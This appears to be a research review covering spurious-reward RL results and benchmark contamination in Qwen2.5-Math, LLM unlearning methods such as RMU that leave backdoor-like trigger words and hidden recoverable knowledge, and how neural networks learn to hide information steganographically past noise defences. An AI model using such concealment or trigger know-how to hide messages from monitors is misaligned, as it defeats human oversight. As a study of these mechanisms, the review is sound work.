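The common token never reaches its upper limit because no probability can exceed 1. If its probability falls below 0.68, only the upward pushes remain. The rare token can reach both limits, and if its probability rises above 0.024, only the downward pushes remain. Clipping can therefore favour tokens that were already likely, even if the rewards are random.

The effect requires several updates on the same answers. At the first update, the old and new probabilities are equal, so ρ is 1 and clipping does nothing. Mao and colleagues note that an engineer can switch clipping on without it ever taking effect.

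### Did clipping strengthen a useful habit?

Shao and colleagues proposed that clipping strengthened habits from pretraining, and that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had a useful one, writing code as part of its reasoning. The share of its answers that did this rose from about 65% before training to more than 90% afterwards, and its accuracy rose too. A model without such a habit would gain nothing from the same clipping bias.

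Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found some support for this mechanism, although they object to drawing conclusions about reasoning from it. Under random rewards, performance stayed flat with two training methods that don't use this clipping, but it could rise or fall considerably with GRPO and with PPO, the older method that introduced the clipping rule. They also tested GRPO on a simple choice problem without a language model. GRPO drifted towards the options that were more likely at the start, while a basic method without clipping did not.

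Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that the bias is strong enough. They derived an upper bound on the average size of the clipping correction. The bound shrinks as the training steps get smaller, and they concluded that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal. The bound is weak evidence by itself, because it is inversely proportional to the smallest probability the model gives any token, so it can be very large when that probability is tiny. They also report gains from random rewards in the Llama and QwQ families, so the effect does not depend on behavior particular to Qwen2.5-Math.

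Chen and colleagues find that clipping makes a model's outputs more predictable, but greater predictability alone was not enough to improve accuracy. This makes sense because a model can also become more confident in wrong answers. Mao and colleagues point out that Shao's team saw occasional high-scoring runs without clipping, so clipping is not necessary for every gain.

### Had the model seen the test?

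Wu and colleagues attribute this effect to the benchmark. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It also answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none exactly and answered only 2% correctly. This is strong evidence that Qwen's training data included MATH-500 problems.

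Random rewards could then help the model recall answers it had memorised. To test this, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic expressions that could not have been in the training data. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged the model.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the recall of memorised solutions to layers 18 to 20, which trigger it, and to later layers that adapt to the retrieved signal. After training with uninformative rewards, the model also predicted the answers better but the problems worse, as one would expect if it had come to rely more on memory than on reasoning.

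Leaked problems cannot explain every case, however, because Mao and colleagues saw large gains on newly generated arithmetic word problems. Chen and colleagues' gains in other model families are weaker evidence against leakage as the only cause, because they too tested mainly on MATH-500.

### Does a stronger model gain more?

Chen and colleagues' explanation is that random rewards do less harm to strong models. If six of eight answers are correct, coin flips reward one wrong answer on average. If only two are correct, they reward three. *Mirage or Method?* also finds that such surprising results depend on whether the model could already solve the task within a number of attempts. But rewarding fewer mistakes explains only why a strong model suffers less, not why it improves, because the average push is still zero.

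Mao and colleagues tested whether the outcome depends on the quality of the answers. They used two checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when training had moved to more selective, task-focused text. The earlier checkpoint solved 2.5% of the arithmetic problems and the later one 13.5%. They then trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards, in 16 pairs of runs.

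| Who wrote the answers | Average gain, earlier checkpoint | Average gain, later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later checkpoint | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The later checkpoint gained more in both cases, although the number of rewarded mistakes was the same. The gain therefore depends on something about the starting model besides the answers it writes.

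The effect of random rewards also depends on the prompt. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the text of every training problem with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. With random tokens alone, no run ever scored above 23%. They suggest that the instruction brings out relevant behaviour, which random rewards then sometimes reinforce by chance.

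Random rewards improve accuracy only sometimes. At the most responsive checkpoint, they raised accuracy by 26.8 points on average, but four of the eight runs accounted for most of the gain. Across 12 checkpoints from that stage of training, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three. Choosing the best run by its test score also uses the correct answers, even if training did not. The averages are therefore a better guide than the highest scores to what an engineer should expect.

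This instability may also explain why Mao and colleagues' results differ from those of Wu and colleagues, who found no reliable gain on new arithmetic. Both teams saw erratic training, but they used different models and problems.

### What the random-reward experiments establish

Random rewards can raise a language model's test scores even though they contain no information about which answers are correct. The gain on MATH-500 is poor evidence of better reasoning, because many of the problems were almost certainly in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data and the model's starting score was artificially low. Some runs also improved on new problems, so leaked test problems don't fully explain the gains.

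Clipping can favour common choices, but researchers disagree about whether the effect is large enough to matter in a language model. The evidence that the starting model affects the outcome is stronger, though nobody has identified the property that makes one checkpoint respond and another not.

A model trained with seeds uses the random letters themselves. Rewards set by independent coin flips have no pattern for a model to use, so every explanation of their effect depends on how the updates act on behaviour the model already has.

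A better test would train several model families on new problems, with and without clipping, and report the average over a preset number of runs. If the average gain disappeared without clipping, Shao and colleagues' explanation would be much stronger. If it remained, the cause would have to be the starting model or the random movement of its weights.

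## Do random targets in unlearning turn forgotten words into triggers?

A random prefix stays in place for one answer, but one method of unlearning uses a single random draw as a training target from the first step to the last. Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a finished model while keeping the rest. Developers might use it for private data, copyrighted text or knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, because retraining a large model without the unwanted text is expensive. They specify what to remove with one set of example texts, the forget set, and what to keep with another, the retain set.

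### How RMU works

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced a method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). Its loss ignores the model's answers and depends only on the activations at one layer. The program keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. For each token of forget text, it computes

forget loss = ‖h − c·u‖²

and for each token of retain text

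retain loss = ‖h − h₀‖²

Here h is the list of activations in the model during training, h₀ is the same list in the frozen copy, u is a random vector of length 1, and c sets the length of the target. Training minimises

forget loss + λ × retain loss

where λ determines how strongly to protect the retain text.

Suppose the layer has only two units and the target c·u is (6, 8). One forget token has activations of (1, −2) and another has (−3, 1), so their losses are 125 and 130. Training moves both tokens' activations towards (6, 8). If both reached it, the later layers would receive the same input for both tokens and could no longer distinguish them. The activations for retain text have to stay where they were, so the network has to distinguish forget text from retain text to satisfy both parts of the loss.

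Li and colleagues tested RMU on the WMDP benchmark, 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. They unlearned only biology and cybersecurity, using biology papers and documents about computer security as the forget sets and Wikipedia text as the retain set. They changed the weights in only three layers, for a few hundred training steps. In Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, accuracy fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity questions. Random guessing gives 25%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

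Some neighbouring subjects were damaged more than the average shows. On MMLU's virology questions, which test ordinary knowledge about viruses, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 25.9%. On computer security it fell from 65% to 45%, while college biology lost only about five points. The network seems to have separated the texts by subject much more than by how dangerous the knowledge was. Li and colleagues point out that RMU can't isolate exactly which knowledge to keep when Wikipedia is the retain set.

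### A random target that never changes

The program draws u once and keeps it throughout training, so c·u is a constant. Training would proceed in the same way if an engineer had chosen the numbers by hand. Fixed random labels can also act as ordinary targets, but the network then has to memorise a separate label for each image. RMU's task is simpler because all the forget text has the same target.

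The target is also less random than it sounds. The program draws each entry of u uniformly between 0 and 1 and then scales the whole vector to length 1, so every entry is positive. Compare two such vectors from separate runs, each with d entries. Before scaling, the average product of two corresponding entries is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the average square of an entry is 1/3. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, is therefore about

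(d × 1/4) / (d × 1/3) = 3/4

Two independently drawn RMU targets have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, which is an angle of about 41 degrees. With 4,096 entries, the similarity falls between 0.74 and 0.76 about 95% of the time. Two independent Gaussian vectors of that size would be almost perpendicular. Each RMU target is about 30 degrees from the direction in which all units have the same positive activation, and about three quarters of its squared length lies along that direction. Two developers who use different random seeds therefore give their models similar targets.

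Drawing a new vector at every step would still give the network an effective target, because under squared error the best constant response to changing targets is their average. For RMU's vectors, that average has equal entries and a length of about 0.87c. For Gaussian vectors it would be zero, so the network would learn to push the layer's activations to zero on forget text.

The direction may not matter much for forgetting. An earlier version of the method pushed activations in a direction meant to resemble a novice's understanding of the subject. Li and colleagues found that its effect came from making the activations larger, and that random vectors of the same length worked as well. They think this works because later layers have trouble processing the enlarged activations.

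*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises such perturbations for ignoring which features they affect. If hazardous and harmless knowledge use overlapping directions, pushing the whole layer towards one vector may damage both. The paper proposes a feature-selective version.

### One word in a wrong answer

Since the network has to recognise forget text, it can lower its loss by using any cue that separates the forget set from the retain set. A word that is common in virology papers and rare in Wikipedia is a good cue, just as black corners are a good cue for a cat if only the cat photographs have been rotated. The word could then trigger the same response in a harmless question.

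Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, describe this as an accidental backdoor. In a backdoor attack, an attacker tampers with the training data so that a particular input pattern, the trigger, makes the model behave as the attacker wants. In unlearning, the developer's forget set serves as the tampered data, because it pairs certain words with a target representation and the network learns the connection. Dang and colleagues stress that the model gains no new malicious ability, but its answer may become wrong or nonsensical when a forget word appears.

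To test this, they took MMLU questions and replaced only one randomly chosen wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", the name of the virus that causes Covid-19 and a frequent term in the forget set. They applied nine unlearning methods to Zephyr-7B.

Three of the methods, RMU, Adaptive RMU and RSV, use random targets. Adaptive RMU adjusts the length of the target to the size of the original activations, and RSV adds a random Gaussian vector to those activations. The other six are preference methods, which have no random target. NPO and a simplified version, SimNPO, lower the probability of the forget text, while DPO trains the model to prefer a refusal such as "I don't know". Each of these three appears twice, with different ways to keep the outputs on retain text from changing, labelled MSE and KL. The last column of the table gives the results with a remedy, random noise augmentation (RNA).

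| Model | MMLU accuracy | With "SARS-CoV-2" as a wrong option | The same test, with RNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4% | 59.8% | – |
| RMU | 56.8% | 47.3% | 52.3% |
| Adaptive RMU | 56.7% | 43.3% | 56.6% |
| RSV | 56.6% | 48.8% | 56.4% |
| NPO + MSE | 56.2% | 43.2% | 46.3% |
| NPO + KL | 55.8% | 29.4% | 48.0% |
| DPO + MSE | 53.5% | 24.9% | 56.0% |
| DPO + KL | 53.7% | 40.8% | 47.1% |
| SimNPO + MSE | 55.9% | 31.2% | 52.5% |
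| SimNPO + KL | 55.9% | 33.3% | 41.9% |

The original model did slightly better with the inserted word, probably because a virus is easy to rule out as the answer to a question about history or law. Every unlearned model did worse, and one fell to chance. Dang and colleagues report average reductions of 23.3 for the random-target methods and 43.3 for the preference methods. These figures appear to be percentages of the original model's accuracy. The accuracies in the table give average losses of about 13 and 26 percentage points.

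The original model's result shows that the word is not simply distracting. Unlearning might still have made the models more fragile in general, which could be checked by inserting an equally unusual word that is not in the forget set. The test also used a very prominent forget word, and rarer ones may do less harm.

The effect of the target's length is more direct evidence that RMU's target matters. When Dang and colleagues increased the length, c, and kept unlearning at layer 7, accuracy on the altered questions tended to fall. Adaptive RMU showed the same trend with its own scaling factor. Developers face a trade-off because the target must still be long enough to cause forgetting. Later layers need longer targets, so Dang and colleagues recommend unlearning at an earlier layer.

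### Methods without random targets do worse

The preference methods never push activations towards a random vector, yet most of them lost more accuracy than any random-target method. A random target therefore can't be the whole cause. The loss also doesn't seem to depend on the unusual geometry of RMU's vector, since RSV uses Gaussian vectors with entries of both signs and still lost accuracy.

All nine methods train the model to behave differently on forget text than on retain text. They give it few examples of forget words in harmless contexts, where it should behave normally. This is enough to turn a word into a cue, whether it triggers a random activation pattern, a refusal or an unlikely string of words. Randomness seems to determine which behaviour the cue triggers and perhaps how strongly.

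Dang and colleagues give a different account of what the methods have in common. They treat the push on the activations as small random noise and use the same second-order expansion as for noisy inputs to argue that it raises the loss on forget text. Because preference methods also raise that loss, Dang and colleagues conclude the two kinds of method are effectively equivalent.

This argument fits RMU poorly. The expansion requires small noise that averages zero and a loss that curves upwards. RMU's vector is entirely positive and deliberately large, and because it is fixed, the slope term doesn't average out. Even if both kinds of method raise the same loss, they could do so through different internal changes.

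The gap between 23.3 and 43.3 also doesn't isolate the effect of randomness, because the methods constrain the model differently. RMU holds many activations in place for each retain token, whereas the preference methods constrain only the model's outputs. The stronger constraint might explain why RMU is less fragile. The earlier version of RMU would be a better comparison because it had the same kind of loss and the same target length but a non-random direction. If "SARS-CoV-2" lowered that model's accuracy by the same amount, the randomness of the direction would not be contributing to the problem.

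### Fresh noise on the retain text

Dang and colleagues propose a remedy called RNA, which adds more noise, this time to the frozen model's activations on retain text. At each training step, RNA draws a small Gaussian vector and adds it to those activations. The unlearned model is trained to match the noisy activations, or the outputs they produce. This is meant to make the model less sensitive to small disturbances, including those that a forget word causes in a harmless question.

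RNA improved all nine results. On average, it restored 66.3% of the lost accuracy for random-target methods and 51.7% for preference methods. The share restored ranged from 18.5% for NPO with MSE to 91.4% for DPO with MSE. Accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions hardly changed, and most results on eight other tests, including common-sense reasoning and truthfulness, changed by less than a percentage point. Accuracy on the WMDP questions rose by between 0.5 and 3.3 points in every case, so the models forgot slightly less.

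Dang and colleagues also tried weight decay and ordinary dropout at a rate of 0.1, but these often failed to help. With NPO and MSE, the model trained with dropout had barely forgotten anything. It scored 51.9% on WMDP, close to the original 54.4%, so its apparently full recovery on the altered questions, at 58.7% accuracy, doesn't show that dropout solved the problem. Weight decay beat RNA in one case, SimNPO with KL, where it reached 45.4%.

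More noise helped only up to a point. As the strength of RNA's noise increased, accuracy on the altered questions first rose and then declined. The theory behind the method predicts a limit, though not the decline. It gives the probability that a forget word no longer raises the loss as approximately

1/2 − (1/π) × arctan[ √(η/ν) / (1 + r) ]

Here η is the variance of the disturbance caused by the forget word, ν is the variance of RNA's noise, and r is how much more sensitive the loss is when the forget word is present. If r = 1 and the two variances are equal, the probability is 35%. Quadrupling RNA's variance raises it to 42%. The probability can't exceed 50% however strong the noise is, so the theorem is a weak guarantee even when its assumptions hold.

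Both of its main assumptions are questionable. One is that a forget word adds small Gaussian noise with an average of zero to the activations. Dang and colleagues support this with measured disturbances, which looked roughly Gaussian and centred near zero along their first two principal components. But if forget words act as triggers for a fixed target, they should push the activations in a consistent direction. Principal component analysis usually subtracts the average first, so it could miss this push.

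The theory also assumes that the finished RNA model's activations equal those of an ordinary unlearned model plus random noise. But the noise is only in the training targets, and the finished model is deterministic. When RNA adds the noise at the same layer where RMU compares activations, it works like label noise and leaves the average gradient unchanged. Any benefit for RMU would have to come from how the weights move from step to step. The experiments still show that RNA works, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

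However, when Dang and colleagues trained the models further on samples from the forget set, the RNA models recovered the forgotten knowledge faster than the other unlearned models. They suggest that the smoother loss that protects harmless questions from the effects of forget words also makes relearning easier.

### Traces in answers to unrelated questions

Forget words are rare in ordinary use, but unlearning also leaves traces in answers unrelated to the forget set. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained a simple classifier to tell whether an output came from an original model or its unlearned version. The classifier was over 90% accurate on responses to prompts unrelated to the forgotten material, and larger models were easier to identify.

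The results depend on the unlearning method and on what the classifier receives. Chen and colleagues used either the text of the answer or the activations from which the model computes its logits. Papernotes' *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, a summary of the paper, gives detection rates of 99% to 100% for NPO from the text alone in Zephyr-7B. RMU was harder to detect from text. Wizwand's *RMU Unlearning Detection on MMLU (test)*, a list of benchmark results, gives these accuracies for it, where guessing would give 50%:

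| Model | RMU detected from answers to MMLU questions |
|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.9% |
| Yi-34B | 95.8% |

With activations, the detection rate for RMU was generally above 90%, according to Papernotes. That doesn't mean someone reading a few answers from a small RMU model could tell it had been altered. The classifier also needed training examples of answers both related and unrelated to the forgotten subjects. When trained only on related answers, its accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions fell to 51.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

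To locate the traces, Chen and colleagues found the direction in which activations varied most and compared the two versions of Yi-34B along it. NPO shifted the activations in the final layer even for unrelated prompts. RMU's shift was not visible there, but it was visible in an earlier layer, closer to the weights that RMU changes. The traces are low-dimensional, meaning a few numbers capture most of the difference between the models. RMU's signal changes nonlinearly as it passes through the network, so no simple shift remains at the end, but a classifier can still find the signal there.

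A fixed random target could easily produce such a low-dimensional trace, because it pushes all the forget text in the same direction and may also affect other text. But NPO, which uses no random target, leaves stronger traces and also causes a larger loss of accuracy in the "SARS-CoV-2" test. It is also unclear how much of the trace is specific to unlearning. Further training for a harmless purpose changes a model too, and a classifier that compares only original and unlearned versions might be detecting any recent change. Testing the classifier on models with other kinds of further training would show whether it detects unlearning in particular.

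The traces are a security problem because an attacker can use them to decide which models are worth investigating. Deepak, Mou and colleagues point out a related privacy risk in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*. Even if nobody can retrieve the forgotten information, an attacker may be able to infer what the developer chose to remove, and so learn something about the training data or the developer's policies.

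### Hidden or removed?

If a forget word can act as a switch, the model may still contain the knowledge it was trained to forget. Li and colleagues' results on this are mixed. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the correct answer from a model's activations, and on RMU models the probes did only slightly better than chance. But further training on the cybersecurity forget set restored performance on the WMDP questions. Li and colleagues concede that, because RMU changed only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

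The two results are compatible. A large constant vector can make a probe fail by masking the useful differences between activations, while the weights of later layers remain intact and work again once the vector is removed.

Unlearning methods that don't use RMU's random target also tend to hide knowledge rather than delete it. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) tested six of them on Yi-6B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with scientific papers, program code and mathematics as the material to forget. A small amount of further training often restored the original behaviour. The version presented at ICML in 2026 sorts the outcomes by whether the forgetting was reversible and whether it ruined the model's general abilities. Permanent forgetting that spared those abilities was exceptionally hard to achieve, although the paper identifies one apparent case.

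*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* identifies vectors in a model's weights that encode particular concepts, then checks whether unlearning changes them. Existing unlearning methods barely changed the vectors and mostly suppressed their effect during inference. Directly ablating the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to attacks.

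*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can appear to have forgotten a language while its weights still make that language easier to relearn. The researchers trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second one, which they called the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's outputs on both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable, so the bilingual model appeared to have forgotten Korean. When both models were then trained on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle. A new network with random starting weights, trained to copy the same oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. All three models behaved almost identically before the Korean training, so the difference must have come from what remained in the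 bilingual model's weights.

### Noise in the weights, followed by distillation

Training one model to copy another's outputs is called distillation. Lee and colleagues turned their observation into an unlearning method. They first suppress the unwanted knowledge with an ordinary method such as RMU, then distil the result into a new network. The new network learns the behaviour but gets little of the hidden knowledge, because the outputs no longer express it. Training a network from scratch is expensive, however, so they also developed a cheaper version called UNDO, which starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

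damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random weights

α ranges from 0, which leaves the model unchanged, to 1, which discards it. β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 shrinks to 0.2, and the program then adds a random number scaled by 0.06. Distillation repairs the damage by training the noised copy to match the unlearned model's outputs.

Here the noise appears only in the starting weights, and the distillation loss does not reward the network for preserving it or for associating it with particular words. RMU instead puts its random vector into the loss, which rewards the network for producing that vector whenever it detects forget text.

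Larger values of α made the forgotten ability harder to restore but also made the repair take longer. On small models that had to forget Korean, or multiplication and division, the strongest setting was as robust as retraining without the unwanted data. It used 60% to 80% as much computation as that retraining and required labels for only 0.01% of the training data. Lee and colleagues also tested RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's internal representations of the unwanted material. It held up well at first but deteriorated under longer retraining to restore the ability, while UNDO remained more robust.

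The random part of the damage mattered little. When Lee and colleagues varied α and β separately, α had the larger effect on robustness, and noise mainly helped when α was very low. In their more realistic test, on a Gemma model with 2 billion weights and the WMDP questions, they set β to zero, so the program added no noise and only multiplied every weight by 0.75. This still made the knowledge harder to restore, so the benefit seems to come from damaging the network and rebuilding it from its outputs, and adding noise is only one way to do the damage.

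In that test, the method also lowered accuracy on MMLU by 4.88% on average, and some other methods offered a similar balance between robust forgetting and general ability. Lee and colleagues think the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training. A developer with the full training data and more computing power could probably recover more of the lost accuracy.

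Distillation may not remove the triggers, though. If the unlearned model gives bad answers whenever a harmless question mentions "SARS-CoV-2", and the distillation text contains such questions, the student will learn to give those answers too. It would lose the hidden knowledge but keep the fragile behaviour. Running Dang and colleagues' test before and after distillation would show whether this happens.

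## Does adding noise stop a network from hiding information in its output?

Steganography means hiding a message inside an output that looks innocent, such as an ordinary picture. A neural network can learn to do this without being designed to, if its loss falls when the output carries information it isn't supposed to show. The best-known case is CycleGAN, an image translator, and several teams have tried to prevent this by adding noise.

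### A photograph hidden in a map

CycleGAN learns to translate between two kinds of image, such as aerial photographs and street maps, without matched pairs to learn from. One network, F, turns photographs into maps, and another, G, turns maps into photographs. Two discriminators push the results to look like real maps and real photographs. That alone would allow F to turn a picture of a harbour into a map of a forest, so the loss also includes a round trip:

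‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

Here x is a photograph and y is a map. Each image has to come back unchanged after translation in both directions.

A map leaves out most of what a photograph shows. Photographs with different roof colours or trees should give the same map, so a correct map doesn't contain enough information for G to restore the original photograph. F can still lower the loss by adding a pattern to the map that encodes the missing details and is too faint for the discriminator to detect.

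Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found such a pattern after training on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. One photograph showed black dots on a white roof. The roof was plain grey in the map, but G put the dots back exactly when it rebuilt the photograph. Amplifying the map's local contrast revealed fine-grained variation in areas that had looked empty.

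They also checked that the changes F makes to a map carry the photograph's details. They edited a tree into a photograph in two places and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G produced a photograph with both trees.

The hidden signal was fragile. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of only 3 brightness levels out of 256 disrupted the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, destroyed it too. Smooth noise, which changes little from one pixel to the next, had hardly any effect, so most of the information must have been in the fine detail.

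G also adapted to the signal. As training went on, the researchers could make G produce a photograph of their choosing with smaller and smaller changes to a map. The sender and receiver were trained together, which affects how well noise can stop them from passing hidden information.

### Noise on the return trip

If faint noise destroys the signal, an obvious defence is to add noise throughout training, so that hiding never pays. Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, added Gaussian noise to the map after F had produced it and before G received it:

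noisy round-trip loss = ‖G(F(x) + noise) − x‖

They chose the weakest noise that made the reconstructions lose details a map should not preserve, such as road texture. In their two main experiments, the noise had a standard deviation of about 8 brightness levels out of 256. One experiment used aerial photographs and maps, and the other used frames from the video game GTA V and segmentation maps, in which each kind of object has its own colour.

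One test for hidden information replaced every colour in a generated map with the nearest one from the proper palette, which wipes out faint variations in shade, and measured how much this increased the error of the reconstructed photograph. If G used only the visible map, the increase should be close to zero. A separate measure, sensitivity, recorded how much the reconstruction changed under added noise of various strengths.

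Noise has been compared with a second defence, the guess discriminator, which receives a photograph and its reconstruction in random order and learns to tell which is which, while the translators learn to fool it.

| Images | Training | Accuracy of the maps | Extra error after replacing colours | Sensitivity to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA V | Ordinary CycleGAN | 22.6% | 27.4 | 447 |
| GTA V | With noise | 24.0% | 9.2 | 94 |
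| GTA V | With guess discriminator | 23.7% | 11.4 | 213 |
| Aerial photographs | Ordinary CycleGAN | 23.3% | 21.8 | 251 |
| Aerial photographs | With noise | 24.2% | 12.3 | 222 |
| Aerial photographs | With guess discriminator | 24.1% | 7.5 | 235 |

Both defences reduced the hiding and slightly improved the maps. Noise worked better on the game, and the guess discriminator worked better on the aerial photographs. Bashkirova and colleagues acknowledge, though, that the guess discriminator still let the network hide some details, such as road markings.

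The runs in the table also differ in how much weight the loss gave the round trip, and a lower weight by itself reduces the benefit of hiding information. In the GTA V experiment, the weight was lower in the noise runs than in the ordinary CycleGAN. The guess discriminator runs used much lower weights still on both datasets. The fairest test of noise is therefore the one on aerial photographs, where the weights matched those of the ordinary CycleGAN. There, noise reduced the extra error by a little under half, from 21.8 to 12.3.

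A low extra error can also come from a network that reconstructs badly in any case. Two other translation systems, UNIT and MUNIT, had extra errors of only 6.4 and 2.5 on GTA V without any defence, but their maps were just 7.5% and 12.6% accurate. Low sensitivity is even harder to interpret, because it could mean either that there is no hidden message or that the message has become strong enough to survive the noise.

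Networks also hid information when a correct translation already contained everything needed to reconstruct the original picture. In a third experiment, they translated pictures of one animated actor into pictures of another in the same pose. Ordinary CycleGAN was still sensitive to faint noise, with a score of 6.5. Training with noise reduced the score to 1.1 and cut the translation error by about a third.

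### Better results without proof of less hiding

In *Focus on Content not Noise*, Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023) wanted CycleGAN to turn drawings of cell nuclei, called masks, into realistic microscope images that could train another network to find nuclei. In one severe case, the generated image showed a single nucleus, yet the network that converts images back into masks restored a mask with many. Training on such pairs would teach the nucleus-finding network to find nuclei that aren't there.

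Utz and colleagues compared Gaussian noise with a denoising network and with a filter that removes the finest half of the detail. Judged by eye, noise and the filter both removed the hidden signal, while the denoiser only reduced it. They also tested how useful the images were by measuring the nuclei-finding network's F1 score, which penalises both missed and false detections. On the more varied of two datasets, the network scored 68.6% with images from ordinary CycleGAN, 74.0% with the filter and 74.7% with the denoiser. With noise it averaged 50.3%, with a standard deviation of 37 points over three runs. Utz and colleagues think the noise made training less stable.

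An earlier experiment found the opposite about usefulness, but it provides little evidence about hiding. Löhdefink and Fingscheidt (2022), in *Improving Performance of Semantic Segmentation CycleGANs by Noise Injection*, trained a CycleGAN to label every pixel of a street scene and then rebuild the scene from the labels. Without noise, the labels' average overlap with the correct regions was 39.4%. It rose to 42.1% with the best strength of Gaussian noise and to 45.1% when they rounded each value to one of four levels. They took the improvement as a sign that the hidden signal was gone.

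This is doubtful, because the reconstructions were almost exactly as accurate with rounding as without it. The network outputs 20 values per pixel, one for each class, so even when each value is rounded to four levels (two bits), a pixel can carry 40 bits. A colour pixel in the original photograph takes only 24. The rounding may have improved the labels for some other reason, perhaps by acting as an ordinary regulariser.

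Strong Gaussian noise did restrict how much information got through. At the highest strength, the squared error of the reconstruction was more than four times as large as without noise, but the label score was 39.5%, no better than without noise. A network can evidently hide less without translating better, so an improvement in one is weak evidence of an improvement in the other.

### How much information noise lets through

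In the 1940s the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how much information a noisy channel can carry. If each value passes through with independent Gaussian noise, the most it can reliably carry, in bits, is

capacity = ½ log₂(1 + signal power / noise power)

Power here means the average squared value, so a signal with a tenth of the noise's standard deviation has a hundredth of the noise's power. The capacity is then ½ log₂(1.01), or about 0.0072 bits per value. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, so it can carry up to about 1,400 bits, enough for about 175 letters of ordinary text.

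Stronger noise reduces this limit but never brings it to zero. Doubling the noise cuts it to about 350 bits. Getting below one bit per picture would take noise nearly 400 times as strong as the signal, which would obliterate the visible picture even if the signal were only one brightness level out of 256. A signal as strong as the noise could carry up to 98,304 bits, and if both were 8 brightness levels, most people would barely notice the signal.

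These upper limits assume ideal coding over many values, and a trained network may fall far short of them. But they do explain why Chu and colleagues' finding that noise of 3 levels ruins the reconstruction is not enough to show that noise stops a network from hiding information. Their networks were trained without noise, so training had not favored a signal that could withstand it.

### Training the sender through the noise

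Engineers who want hidden messages to survive do almost exactly what Bashkirova and colleagues did to prevent them. A digital watermark is a hidden mark that shows, for instance, who owns a picture, and it is useless if it disappears when someone compresses or crops the file. Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *HiDDeN*, trained an encoder to put a message into a picture and a decoder to read it back, with a layer between them that distorts the picture. An adversary network learned to spot altered pictures. For watermarks, the loss was

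message error + 0.7 × change to the picture + 0.001 × penalty for detection

In both designs, the noise is added between the encoder and the decoder, and the loss falls when information reaches the decoder. Gradients pass back through the noise to the encoder, so training can change both how the message is stored and how the decoder reads it.

The system hid 30-bit messages in pictures of 128 by 128 pixels. When trained without distortion, it read only 50% of bits correctly after JPEG compression, the same as guessing. When trained with a simulated version of JPEG, it read 85% correctly after real JPEG compression. A single system trained on many distortions was often nearly as good as systems trained for one. For example, when most of the altered pixels were swapped back for the originals, it read 94% of bits correctly, compared with 97% for the specialised system.

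Zhu and colleagues estimated that the error-correcting code they considered would recover everything at 95% accuracy and almost nothing at 90%, so it would be of little use at 85%. If the errors are independent, though, 30 bits at 85% accuracy still contain about 12 bits of information, which a better code spread over many pictures could in principle extract.

Protecting the hidden information meant altering the picture more. One of the systems trained for JPEG compression changed the picture's brightness about 28 times as much, measured by squared difference, as the system trained without distortion. It withstood the noise partly by using a stronger signal, as did the hidden units that enlarged their activations and the agents whose messages turned into bits.

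*What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (Bistroń and Piotrowski, 2026) reports that training through distortion remains the most widely used way to make watermarks robust. The distortions go well beyond compression. *When Denoising Becomes Unsigning* (2026) describes StegaStamp, a system trained so that its messages survive when someone prints a picture and photographs the print.

Training the encoder on the noise seems to matter. Bistroń and Piotrowski froze the encoder and trained only the decoder on distorted pictures. Training on video compression made the decoder worse at recovering messages, even at the compression settings used in training. Other systems have gained from training the decoder alone, but only after joint training, when the encoder could already have adapted. A defender would therefore do better with noise that the encoder never trained on, provided that it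 also disrupts messages built to survive other distortions.

### Distortions the networks have not seen

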